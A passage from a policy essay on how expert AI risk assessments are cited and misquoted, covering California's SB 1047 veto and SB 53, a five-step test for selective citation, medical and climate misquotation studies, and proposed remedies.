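The ozone dispute is the hardest case for Sarewitz's argument to explain, because evidence seems to have helped end it. Scientists had warned that chemicals called CFCs, used in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light. *The Skeptics vs. the Ozone Hole* recounts how a few sceptics with corporate and political support helped delay controls for years. Scientists discovered the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985. Governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol two years later, and the US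 Senate ratified it unanimously, as Benedick (2005) told a Senate hearing.

Sarewitz anticipated this example in a footnote. He thought the problem was easier than most because it had a single main chemical cause. Governments were also willing to act before scientists had answered the main questions, and DuPont had developed substitutes. The Institute for Science and Society summarises a related objection in *Professor Reiner Grundmann has published a paper in Geoscience*. Grundmann questions whether science drives policy at all, and whether policymakers need a single international assessment that speaks with "one voice". His doubts would apply equally to the AI panels.

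These objections are good reasons not to treat ozone as a model for every dispute, but after the discovery sceptics could no longer plausibly claim that the ozone layer was safe. Evidence that criminals have used AI in cyberattacks similarly undermines the claim that all of AI's risks are hypothetical. It removes one reason for spending nothing on prevention, though it doesn't establish how much to spend.

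Ozone is a troubling precedent for people who want to wait, however, because the discovery that weakened the sceptics' case was of damage that had already happened. By 1987, about half of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing. Transformer observes that, with AI, people would ideally never see that kind of evidence.

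## Whether citation changed a decision: California's SB 53

California offers the best test so far of whether an expert report on AI has changed a law. State Senator Scott Wiener wrote two bills on the most advanced AI models. Governor Newsom vetoed the first in 2024 and convened a group of experts. Wiener rewrote the second bill, SB 53, after they reported, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. Legislative staff analysed the bill at several stages, so readers can see which clauses were added after the report and which were later removed.

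### The veto of SB 1047

Wiener's first bill, SB 1047, applied to models whose training cost over $100 million and used more than 10^26 floating-point operations, a measure of computation. Developers would have had to write a safety plan before training, keep the ability to shut the model down, and hire an outside auditor. The bill would also have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and would have created a state board to oversee the rules.

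In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), Newsom wrote that a California-only approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science". He objected to rules "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis", meaning a study of where AI capabilities are heading. According to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024), he announced work on such an analysis in the same statement as the veto.

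Wiener replied in a press release that it was patently absurd to suggest SB 1047 lacked empirical support, because "some of the leading AI minds on the planet" had crafted it. This defends the drafters' qualifications but doesn't identify their evidence.

Newsom had other objections that trajectory analysis could not have resolved. He thought a law covering only the largest models might give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous. He also complained that SB 1047 did not consider whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. Yet he signed SB 53, which has the same computing threshold as SB 1047 and puts its heaviest duties on companies with revenue above $500 million. This suggests that the focus on size was not decisive in 2024.

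Newsom's choice of experts also gave supporters of SB 1047 some reason for suspicion. Fortune (2024) described Fei-Fei Li, one of the group's three leaders, as a vocal opponent of the bill and noted that her AI start-up had raised $230 million. Announcing a study while rejecting a bill looks like what Weiss called tactical use. But Li's group went on to support several measures that resembled those in SB 1047, including outside assessment of models, so it did not reject the bill's ideas, even if Newsom had hoped it would.

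### The bill before and after the experts reported

The first version of SB 53 was much narrower than SB 1047. It contained protections for whistleblowers at AI companies and a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for academics and start-ups. The subject line of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 16 July, still lists only CalCompute, foundation models and whistleblowers.

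Bommasani and colleagues published the working group's final report on 17 June, without backing any bill. On 8 July, Wiener amended SB 53 to require the largest developers to publish a safety plan and a report on each new model, and to tell the Attorney General about serious incidents.

These dates are consistent with instrumental use, and some of the wording is better evidence for it. Bommasani and colleagues, discussing which companies a law should cover, compare thresholds by how early a company can tell that it is covered, how easily the threshold can be measured, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Wiener's July draft required the Attorney General to consider almost the same three things when updating the definition of a large developer. The drafters are unlikely to have thought of these independently.

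The main duties, however, were older than the report. This table compares SB 53 with SB 1047 and with New York's RAISE Act, which had recently passed both houses there, as the committee described it:

| Duty | SB 1047, 2024 | RAISE Act, June 2025 | SB 53, July 2025 | SB 53, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days | Within 15 days |
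| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes | Employees and contractors | Employees who work on severe risks |
| Outside audit | Yes | Yes | From 2030 | None |
| Highest penalty | 10% of the cost of training compute, 30% for repeat offences | $10 million, $30 million for repeat offences | $10 million | $1 million |

Wiener also had other recent models to copy. Anthropic published its own proposal for transparency rules on 7 July, the day before his amendments. The committee names SB 1047 and the EU's AI Act, alongside the working group, as inspirations for deciding which companies to cover.

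The report therefore seems to have influenced how Wiener wrote these duties more than whether he proposed them. It's harder to say why SB 53 was so much milder than SB 1047, with no ban on release, no required shutdown capability and no new board. Bommasani and colleagues mostly emphasized transparency, so Wiener may have been following them. But he had also just lost SB 1047 to a veto, which gave him good reason to write a milder bill anyway.

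Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and signed SB 53, but the bills were different, so this sequence doesn't show whether he would have signed SB 53 without the report, or SB 1047 with it. The report probably made signing easier to defend, because he had asked for science and supporters could now cite his own experts.

### A passage that became a clause

The report's section on changes since the veto comes closest to the trajectory analysis Newsom had requested. Most of its evidence on dangerous capabilities comes from the developers. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. Google disclosed that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early-warning threshold for cyberattacks.

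The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted both disclosures in July and noticed that each relied on a threshold for dangerous capabilities. In his draft, Wiener had asked developers to describe their tests but not their thresholds. He agreed to an amendment requiring them to publish the thresholds and explain what they would do when a model reached one.

This is the clearest documented case of instrumental use in the bill's history. Staff found evidence in the report, identified a gap in the draft and proposed a clause to fill it. The September version kept the clause in simpler form. The clause was also easy for companies to accept, since many already published thresholds, and the committee's extracts from the main business coalition's September letter contain no objection to it.

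### How supporters quoted the reports

The July analysis is fairly balanced on uncertainty. The committee quotes the 2025 International AI Safety Report on both sides of the evidence dilemma, in the opening synopsis and again later. It also separates harms that have already occurred, such as deepfakes and privacy violations, from "more speculative risks" such as loss of control.

The committee writes that Newsom's veto message "emphasized the importance of addressing the evidence dilemma", but he never used the term, and the edition the committee quotes came out four months after the veto. Staff had started using the experts' term to explain an earlier political dispute. This may be an example of the slower influence Weiss described, in which research gives officials a way to understand a problem.

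In two places the committee claims more than the working group did. Bommasani and colleagues write that better outside assessment of the energy industry could have helped policymakers make "more thoughtful decisions" about climate change. The committee restates this as a claim that independent audits "could have altered the trajectory of the climate crisis". The committee also repeats the working group's comparison with tobacco companies but omits the caveat that it isn't meant to suggest AI companies share those companies' motives.

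Wiener's own statement, which the committee reproduces, says that the working group emphasised "the growing evidence" for severe risks such as AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. This omits an important word from Bommasani and colleagues, who describe the evidence as "unclear but growing" and add that some experts think the risks are decades away. A different bill analysis published by the California Legislature repeats Wiener's version.

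Wiener had some basis for his claim, because Bommasani and colleagues also write, without the word "unclear", that evidence on weapons and loss of control had grown since their March draft. But their phrase "unclear but growing" was already a summary of the divided views in the International AI Safety Report, and little of the doubt remained in Wiener's statement.

Secure AI Project, which sponsored the bill with Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, quoted the phrase more fully. Its letter, written with a coalition of advocacy groups, keeps "unclear" and acknowledges that the report endorses no specific legislation. It then matches provisions of the bill to passages in the report:

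- It pairs the safety plan with a passage on disclosing risks and the measures taken against them.
- It pairs the report on each new model with a passage on testing before release.
- It pairs incident reporting with the recommendation to combine mandatory reports from developers with voluntary reports from users.
- It pairs whistleblower protection with the observation that a dangerous act may break a company's policy without breaking any law.

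These quotations are mostly fair, and the format makes them easy to check. But because the list starts from the bill, it can't show what the bill leaves out. Bommasani and colleagues support outside evaluation at length, but Wiener's 8 July draft didn't require it, and the letter has no entry for it. The letter mentions outside evaluations only in a quotation about publishing their results.

### How opponents quoted them

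Two business groups opposed the July draft in very different ways. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, never mentions the working group in the letter that the committee reproduces. It calls the risks the bill addresses hypothetical and attacks a $100 million threshold for computing costs, although the version before the committee had no such threshold. It also gave up a useful argument by ignoring the report, since Bommasani and colleagues also have doubts about thresholds based on computing power.

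The California Chamber of Commerce, writing with a coalition of technology trade groups, used the report much more skilfully. It offered to drop its opposition if Wiener amended the bill, and it presented many of its requests as ways to bring SB 53 closer to the views of the governor's own experts.

Some of the coalition's quotations were selective. It quoted the working group's view that computing thresholds, "if used at all", work best as a first filter, to argue against defining coverage by computing power. The committee also quoted the next sentence, in which Bommasani and colleagues say that computing power may still be "the most attractive option" among measures of cost. A legislator who read only the coalition's letter would have thought the experts were more opposed to the threshold than they were.

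Both sides also quoted the same sentence on marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond existing tools. The committee thought the bill already met this test because a frontier model can guide someone through making a pathogen, whereas a search engine only finds information. The coalition replied that the draft covered things ordinary software can already do, such as assisting in a cyberattack. This was a good objection, since password-cracking programs also assist in cyberattacks.

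The September version partly met it. Cyberattacks now counted only if the model acted without meaningful human oversight, and the bill excluded risks from information that people could find in much the same form elsewhere. So a concept from the report may have changed the text because opponents cited it. But the report may not have persuaded anyone, since SB 1047 had contained a similar exclusion for public information and the coalition had plenty of influence without the report.

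The coalition's strongest citation came in its second letter, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reproduces in its analysis for a hearing on 11 September. The letter cites a report by Bommasani and colleagues, which cautions against generic thresholds based on the developer because small companies, such as DeepSeek, can build powerful and risky models. In July, however, the committee had cited the report's doubts about computing power as a reason to add such a threshold, set at $100 million in revenue and raised to $500 million by September.

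The committee could answer that the law also uses a computing threshold, so it doesn't cover a large retailer that is only experimenting with AI. Smaller developers of frontier models still have to report incidents and publish basic information. But they don't have to publish a safety plan, so the coalition was right that the bill had moved away from the experts on this point.

Another citation in the same letter doesn't support the coalition's claim. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state's emergency office confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The coalition says the working group "warns against this level of disclosure," but the passage it quotes is about handling specific vulnerabilities carefully before wider disclosure, not about confidential summaries. Bommasani and colleagues write elsewhere that disclosure to a limited audience, such as a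 government agency, may be appropriate, and they want oversight to cover internal testing as well as released models.

Comparing the coalition's July requests with the September version shows how much it gained:

| Request in July | September version |
|---|---|
| Let developers rely on the documents they already publish with new models | Accepted |
| Limit the Attorney General's power to redefine who is covered | Accepted; a state department now advises the Legislature |
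| Stop classing contractors as employees, perhaps by using a wider term for both | Went further; contractors lost protection |
| Penalise false statements only if they are deliberate or reckless | Partly accepted; the bill exempts reasonable statements made in good faith |
| Allow more time to investigate incidents | Mostly rejected; developers have 15 days but can amend a report |
| Base coverage on a model's risk, whatever the developer's size | Mostly rejected; the revenue threshold rose |
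| Give companies 60 days to correct violations | Rejected |

The coalition quoted the report in support of only some of these requests, and those requests were not consistently more successful than the others. It mostly lost on coverage, where it quoted the report directly, but got more than it had asked for on contractors, where it quoted nothing.

### What happened to the audit duty

Outside auditing is the best test in SB 53 of whether the experts persuaded anyone, because companies opposed it. A recommendation that companies welcome can become law without the experts' influence.

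In July the committee called audits "arguably the most significant difference" between SB 53 and the RAISE Act, and described them as a key element of the working group's report that the bill had not yet addressed. Wiener agreed to add an audit requirement. From 2030, each large developer would have to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it had followed its own safety plan and whether the plan was clear enough to judge compliance. The auditor would send a summary to the Attorney General.

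The committee argued for the amendment openly and well. It quoted the working group's account of how commenters on the group's draft had described outside evaluation as immature and lacking agreed standards. It answered the objection by delaying the duty until 2030 to give an auditing industry time to develop. It concluded that the bill's aims "will necessarily require third-party verification".

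The July amendment, however, differed somewhat from what the experts supported. Bommasani and colleagues mainly support evaluation by people with no commercial or contractual ties to the developer, which they contrast with work by contractors. Under the amendment, the developer would have hired the auditor. The auditor would have compared the company's conduct with the company's own plan, without necessarily testing the model, so a company with an undemanding plan could have passed every year. But Bommasani and colleagues also speak well of third-party auditing, and the amendment was closer to their report than having no audit.

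By September the bill no longer required audits. The committee lists this first among 13 ways the bill had been narrowed "to address opposition concerns", but it cites no new evidence against audits. Bommasani and colleagues had not revised their report, and the 2030 start date had already addressed the immaturity of the auditing industry.

The committee met again on 11 September because the Assembly had substantially amended the bill since July. According to CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), the chair allowed each side two witnesses, with two minutes each. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Assembly Committee Rollcalls* (2025) record 12 votes for the version without audits and one against. Members weren't necessarily rejecting what their staff had written in July, because if they didn't vote for this bill, they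 risked having none that year.

Capability thresholds and audits entered the bill through the same July amendments, and the committee justified both by quoting the same report. The thresholds, which matched what many companies already did, stayed. The audits were removed to meet opponents' concerns, and every opponent on the committee's September list is a business group. Two clauses can't establish a general rule, but the report's support doesn't seem to have been enough to keep the audits in the bill.

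Wiener can reasonably argue that a bill with audits might have been vetoed, as SB 1047 was, and that the report would then have led to no law. SB 53 kept most of the report's other main ideas, including published safety practices, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. A legislator who gives up one recommendation to save several others may still be taking the experts seriously.

But the bill's findings, as drafted in July, had already left this recommendation out. They follow the working group's principles almost word for word, with two cuts. Bommasani and colleagues name "whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations, and public-facing information sharing" as key instruments of transparency, and the draft lists only the first and last. They also write that transparency can build public trust "as part of a trust-but-verify approach", and the draft omits that phrase. Both cuts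 removed words about checking what companies say. The committee's July amendments added the audits but didn't restore either phrase.

In September the committee was fairly candid about the result. It wrote that the bill incorporated "some of" the working group's recommendations, whereas in July it had written "major provisions and recommendations." It also said that the removed audits had matched the group's emphasis on independent evaluation. But its new comparison with the RAISE Act left out audits, the difference it had ranked first in July.

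Anthropic supported the September version. It wrote in its letter that the working group had endorsed "trust but verify" and that SB 53 "implements this principle through disclosure requirements". Disclosure covers only part of the principle. Bommasani and colleagues write that transparency is often insufficient and "requires supplementary verification mechanisms". Under the final law, a large developer has to describe how it uses outside evaluators and how involved they were with each new model, but it doesn't have to use them.

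The law leaves other ways to check a company's claims. It protects employees who work on severe risks when they report violations, and Bommasani and colleagues count this protection as a support for verification. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million from a large developer that breaks its own safety plan. But someone has to discover the breach first, and SB 53 gives outside testers no whistleblower protection if they do, because the amendments that removed the audits also removed that protection for contractors.

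## Whether selective citation can be detected and reduced

California's legislators could see what the business coalition had left out of its quotation on computing thresholds because the Assembly committee's analysis also included the next sentence of the experts' report. Most people who read a press release or hear a speech aren't shown the omitted text, but they can find it themselves, often in a few minutes, by searching a copy of the report.

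### A test in five steps

1. Find the passage, in the edition that the writer cites.
2. Compare the wording.
3. Check whether the experts' level of confidence has survived. "May" sometimes turns into "will", and "some experts" into "experts".
4. Look for a finding on the same point that cuts the other way, starting with the next few sentences.
5. Ask whether the writer's conclusion needs a premise that the report doesn't supply.

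Here is the test applied to citations by two advocates, a software vendor, a sceptic and a legislator:

| Step | Campos and Touzet: "the scientific consensus" | Agrawal of Zoho: "deeply uncertain" | Forum post: the evidence dilemma | Senator Wiener: "the growing evidence" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Passage | None; they describe the whole report | Found | Found | Found |
| 2. Wording | "Consensus" doesn't fit the split views | Exact | Exact, though the writer calls it advocacy | Drops "unclear" from "unclear but growing" |
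| 3. Confidence | Raised | Kept | Kept | Raised |
| 4. Other side | Omits experts who doubt loss of control | No obvious omission | Omits the early-warning systems described next | Omits experts who think the risks are decades away |
| 5. Extra premise | A new forum would reduce the risks | Uncertainty calls for regulation | Policy needs a minimum standard of evidence | The bill's duties are worth their cost |

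Agrawal passes the first four steps, so objections to his argument should address regulation rather than his quotation. Nearly every policy argument needs a premise at the fifth step, and it is often the kind of value judgement that Sarewitz thought research couldn't settle.

The fourth step takes the most judgement, because people can disagree about what counts as the same point. A reader should also search the whole report before accusing anyone of selective citation. Wiener left out the word "unclear", for example, but wording elsewhere in the California report partly excuses the omission.

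The test can't identify strategic citation, and it is useless when a government never mentions the report.

### Misquotation in medicine

Researchers often misquote each other even outside political campaigns. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) combined 46 studies that checked about 32,000 claims in medical texts against their cited sources. It estimates that 16.9% of the claims misrepresented the source in some way and 8.0% did so seriously.

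In one serious error, writers stated that patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, have an intact immediate memory span, but the sources they cited never mentioned the syndrome. In a minor error, writers reported "42 patients" when the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients.

Error rates vary widely around the average, and Baethge and Jergas calculate that a similar new study could plausibly find a rate anywhere from 5% to 46%. They found no improvement over about 40 years. *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) gave a higher estimate of 25.4%, but the older studies give 17.0% when counted with the new method.

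Some of this carries over to AI. Agreement between the people checking quotations averaged 0.73 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect) in the seven studies that measured it, so trained readers can apply the first three steps fairly consistently. One of the 46 studies covered mental health policy documents, so the method isn't limited to journals.

The error rate itself doesn't carry over to policy debates. Lobbyists have more reason than doctors to misrepresent a source, but they also have opponents who may check. Baethge and Jergas also say they didn't measure selectivity, so even in medicine their figures don't show how often writers omit the other side.

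### How repeated citation creates authority

*How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (Greenberg, 2009) examines selective citation in research on the claim that beta amyloid, a protein known from Alzheimer's disease, also damages muscle in patients with inclusion body myositis. Greenberg, a neurologist, collected all 242 papers in a large medical index that discussed the claim and traced the 675 citations between them.

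Ten of the papers contained the main experimental data. The four that supported the claim received 94% of the 214 citations to these data, and the six that weakened or refuted it received the other 6%. Two of those six came from the same laboratory as the four supportive papers, so other researchers weren't just favouring a famous group. Nobody published a rebuttal of the data against the claim.

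Greenberg also found papers that changed the meaning of what they cited. In one experiment, researchers found no sign of the protein in three of five patients and found it in only a few muscle fibres in the other two. Three later papers cited this as confirmation. Other writers cited a hypothesis as fact without any new experiment to support it.

Review articles spread the belief. Greenberg counted more than 220,000 chains of supportive citations between papers, and 95% passed through four reviews by the same research group. When he simulated a literature in which every supportive statement also acknowledged the critical data, five of the six neglected papers became authorities.

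He studied only one claim, so 94% isn't a general rate of bias, but other researchers have found similar patterns. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* reviews 51 studies of an operation to remove cancer that has spread to the lungs. In their citation network, an article questioning the operation was cited only twice. *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support* uses similar methods outside medicine, looking for chains of citations that end in a document that gives no source or never makes the claim.

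AI assessments are reviews too, so they could spread errors in the same way. An official who cites the 2026 edition on cyberattacks is relying partly on security analyses by AI companies. Baethge and Jergas advise authors to read the original study rather than quote it from a review. Ministers need reviews because they can't realistically read all the studies, but they could say "AI companies report" when the evidence comes from those companies.

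Wiener's phrase "growing evidence" is a small example of such a chain. A bill analysis repeated it, and anyone who cites that analysis is three steps away from the 2025 international report and may not know that the experts in the report disagreed.

Citing both sides would have corrected the muscle literature because experiments had already produced data against the claim. Fair citation of experts on loss of control would still leave readers unsure, because the experts are unsure.

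### Journalists, parties and lobbies on climate change

The IPCC's reports are a closer comparison, because campaigners and politicians quote them, as do scientists. In *How certain is 'certain'?*, Collins and Nerlich collected 1,906 English-language news items that mentioned the IPCC around the release of its September 2013 report, to see whether they told readers that phrases such as "extremely likely" stood for fixed probabilities. Only 272 items, or 14%, conveyed this at least indirectly, and 47 explained it outright.

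The 14% figure is somewhat unfair to journalists, since many of the items mentioned the IPCC without discussing certainty. Among the 923 that did discuss it, the share was 29%. Journalists mostly copied the words correctly, putting "extremely likely" in quotation marks in 374 of its 449 appearances, but they usually didn't convey what the phrase meant.

Politicians who accept the science can still be selective. *How politicians respond to climate change* (Discover Society, 2019) summarises an analysis of speeches by British MPs, who generally accepted the scientific consensus but ignored the risks of abrupt or irreversible change and preferred to talk about immediate, technical solutions. A minister who praises an AI report and then discusses only software vulnerabilities may be doing something similar.

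American parties often don't cite the same research. *Partisan Disparities in the Use of Science in Policy* (Furnas, LaPira and Wang, 2024) analyses about 49,000 documents from congressional committees and 191,000 from think tanks. Documents from Democratic-controlled committees were nearly 1.8 times as likely to cite science as those from Republican-controlled committees. The difference remained among documents with very similar content.

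In *Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential*, Furnas and Wang (2026) looked at papers that policy documents had cited at least twice. Both sides had cited 6.7% of them, compared with the 14.1% expected if party made no difference. In computer science, the overlap was 20–25% of the expected rate.

These data end before the AI assessments began, and citation counts don't show whether anyone quoted fairly. But the data do suggest that it is unusual for campaigners, companies and sceptics to all cite the same report.

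Lobbies can also try to influence a report before anyone quotes it. The Intercept (2022) describes how the Global Climate Coalition, an industry group, worked to steer the IPCC and UN climate conferences towards voluntary measures. If a lobby gets a sentence softened in draft, anyone who later quotes that sentence accurately will pass every step of the test. Outsiders can't check the AI reports for this without seeing the reviewers' comments.

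### A study of who cites the AI reports

No one seems to have systematically tracked who cites AI risk assessments in policy documents, or how fairly. The examples in earlier sections show how each camp has cited these assessments, but not which camp cites selectively most often.

A research team could start with Overton, the database behind the American studies. *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy* (2026) explains that Overton covers documents from think tanks, campaign groups and international organisations as well as governments. Overton also records when one policy document cites another, which matters because a database might class the AI reports as either research or policy.

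The sample would include every document since May 2024 that cites an edition of the International AI Safety Report, the California report or the UN panel's report. The team would have to add consultation responses, parliamentary speeches and company posts by hand, since Overton may miss many of them. It would also need similar documents that don't cite the reports. Otherwise a company that ignored the reports would look more careful than one that quoted them ten times and made one mistake.

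The team would code each claim separately. *Does citation matter?*, a study of 86 Australian policy documents on childhood obesity, recorded whether each citation supported an argument, a decision or a statement, and whether it appeared alone. Two coders could do the same here and add the medical categories of serious and minor error.

Omissions are harder to code. A group that includes people from each camp could list the passages that qualify each main finding before anyone reads the citing documents. For the 2025 consensus that existing systems couldn't escape human control, the list would include the experts' disagreement about the next several years. Coders would then check quotations against the list, with the writers' names removed.

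For each camp, the team would calculate how often its citations were inaccurate, how often they left out a listed qualification, and how often the omission helped the camp's case. If one camp misquoted sources 17% of the time, the rate found in medicine, and another did so 30% of the time, the team would need about 170 quotations from each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would need more if many quotations came from the same documents.

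### Changing how the experts write

One proposed remedy is a standard scale of confidence, such as the IPCC's, in which "very likely" means a probability above 90%. The IPCC scale has a mixed record. Janzwood (2020), in *Confident, likely, or both?*, notes that the IPCC hadn't updated its framework since 2010, despite criticism that its authors applied it inconsistently. Collins and Nerlich found that newspapers rarely explained the scale.

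A scale can also give people new material to quote selectively. Herrando-Pérez, Bradshaw and colleagues, in *Statistical Language Backs Conservatism in Climate-Change Assessments*, found that the average confidence expressed in the IPCC's 2013 science report was only "medium", although they consider human-caused climate change settled. A lobbyist could quote that average accurately and still mislead people.

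The AI panel would have a harder time agreeing on probabilities, especially for loss of control, but it could more easily count how many of its members hold a view. "Eleven of 30 writers consider this likely", to take an invented example, would be much more informative than "some experts". The count would describe only the panel, because the writers aren't a random sample of the field, but a campaigner couldn't present those 11 as a majority.

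Another remedy is to put each finding and its main qualification in the same sentence. Bengio and colleagues come close when they report that leading systems achieved gold-medal performance on International Mathematical Olympiad questions and add that such systems still fail at some seemingly simple tasks. However, the qualification comes two sentences later, where a hurried writer could drop it. It would be harder to quote the finding alone from a sentence like "AI systems solve olympiad problems but struggle to count objects in a picture."

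I'd try this before a confidence scale because it takes only a little editing and makes some sentences clumsy, though the experts would still have to agree on which qualification matters most. I haven't found evidence that it works, but a test would be cheap. Researchers could give two groups of parliamentary staff different versions of a summary, ask them to write briefings, and compare how many qualifications each group kept.

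### Line-by-line government approval

*A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) describes the plenary meeting where government delegates discuss each sentence of an IPCC summary with the scientists and must reach consensus. Government review and approval tend to lengthen the summaries, which grew by 17% to 53% in recent assessments.

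Governments may find it harder to disown a summary they have approved. De Pryck writes in *Governmental Approval* that approval turns member states into active participants and gives them ownership of the content.

But governments use the meeting to protect their interests. *Politics of approval* describes it as their last opportunity to control what a report means. At the session on the IPCC's most recent synthesis report, delegates from 195 nations argued for a week. According to EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text*, major emitters and fossil fuel producers, including the United States, China and Saudi Arabia, weakened the message. In effect, the selection then happens in the report itself rather than in how people quote it, and readers will have more trouble noticing it.

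Requiring governments to approve a summary is also slow. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Delays and Disagreements* warns that disputes over the timetable for the next climate assessment could leave governments without the latest science when they review progress under the Paris Agreement. A similar delay would do more damage to an AI report, which is already months out of date when it is published. The United States, which declined to endorse the 2026 edition, could also have blocked sentences in a summary that required its consent. I think the drawbacks outweigh the benefits for AI.

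### Updates and corrections

More frequent updates would stop people quoting outdated findings. The panel has already tried this with two short updates in late 2025, and Bengio's note about OpenAI's o3 model came out even faster. After the break-ins of summer 2026, a note listing which findings about loss of control still held as of its date would have helped every camp.

Updates may not do much about selective citation, though. Each new edition gives a writer another version of the evidence dilemma to choose from. *Framing the climate crisis* (2024) used automated text analysis to study how journalists and interest groups framed IPCC reports from 2013 to 2022. It found limited changes in the tone and content of news stories and environmental groups' statements, which suggests that people can absorb a new report without changing how they talk about the subject.

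The experts could also correct misquotations publicly. In a precedent from climate policy, the Grantham Research Institute at the London School of Economics published a notice in September 2017 headed *MP misrepresents findings of climate change researchers*. A single notice doesn't show whether corrections change anyone's behaviour, and people who saw the original claim may never see the correction.

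Corrections probably work best when they reach decision-makers before a vote, as the California committee's analysis did. Legislative staff can make these corrections without involving the experts, and committees could help by asking for a page number with every quotation from an expert report. Baethge and Jergas suggest similar measures for medical journals, including spot checks and a signed statement that the quotations are correct. They admit that people have recommended several remedies for years without improvement.

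They also suggest that AI tools could help with checking, though these may repeat errors already in the literature. A language model could probably find a passage and compare the wording quickly. I'd be more cautious about letting one decide whether an omission was unfair.

If the AI panel itself corrected people who cited it selectively, it would have to treat the camps evenly or look like a campaign group. Bengio argues publicly for stronger precautions, so a correction from him might look partisan even if it was right. The secretariat has a different problem, because part of it belongs to the British government, whose own web page overstates the report's independence. A small group of writers with different views could publish a log of corrections instead, but this would take time they could spend on the next edition.

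### A report that nobody can use

Advocates and trade associations now summarise the report for their members because they find it useful, and this editing could make it less so. If the experts hedged every sentence until no camp could use it, fewer people might read it. Legislators don't necessarily absorb expert reports on their own. Kenny and Geese (2025) mention a 2010 survey in which Peruvian legislators showed poor knowledge of statements based on the IPCC's 2007 report.

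A report that appeals to several camps can still be useful to each of them. Furnas and Wang found that think tank documents citing research used by both American parties received about 37% more citations in policy documents than those citing only one-sided research, after allowing for factors such as topic and year. Among right-of-centre think tanks, the difference was 65%. The study can't show that citing shared research caused the extra attention, but it gives no sign that appealing to both sides makes research easier to ignore.

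The objection is strongest against heavy hedging. A short sentence that states both a finding and its limit can still be memorable and useful to an advocate.

Confidence scales, paired findings and public corrections do nothing when a government sets the report aside, because they only affect people who quote it. Faster updates would make it harder to dismiss the evidence as out of date, but the US government has never given that as its reason. Having governments approve the report line by line might embarrass one that later ignored the text, though a determined government could refuse to approve it or leave the process.

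Requiring ministers to reply to an assessment would address the problem more directly. British ministers already have to answer select committees' recommendations, and Parliament could ask them to respond to an assessment's main findings in the same way. "We accept this finding and don't intend to act on it" would be an acceptable reply, which voters could then judge. But a government that wanted to avoid the subject would have little reason to support this requirement.
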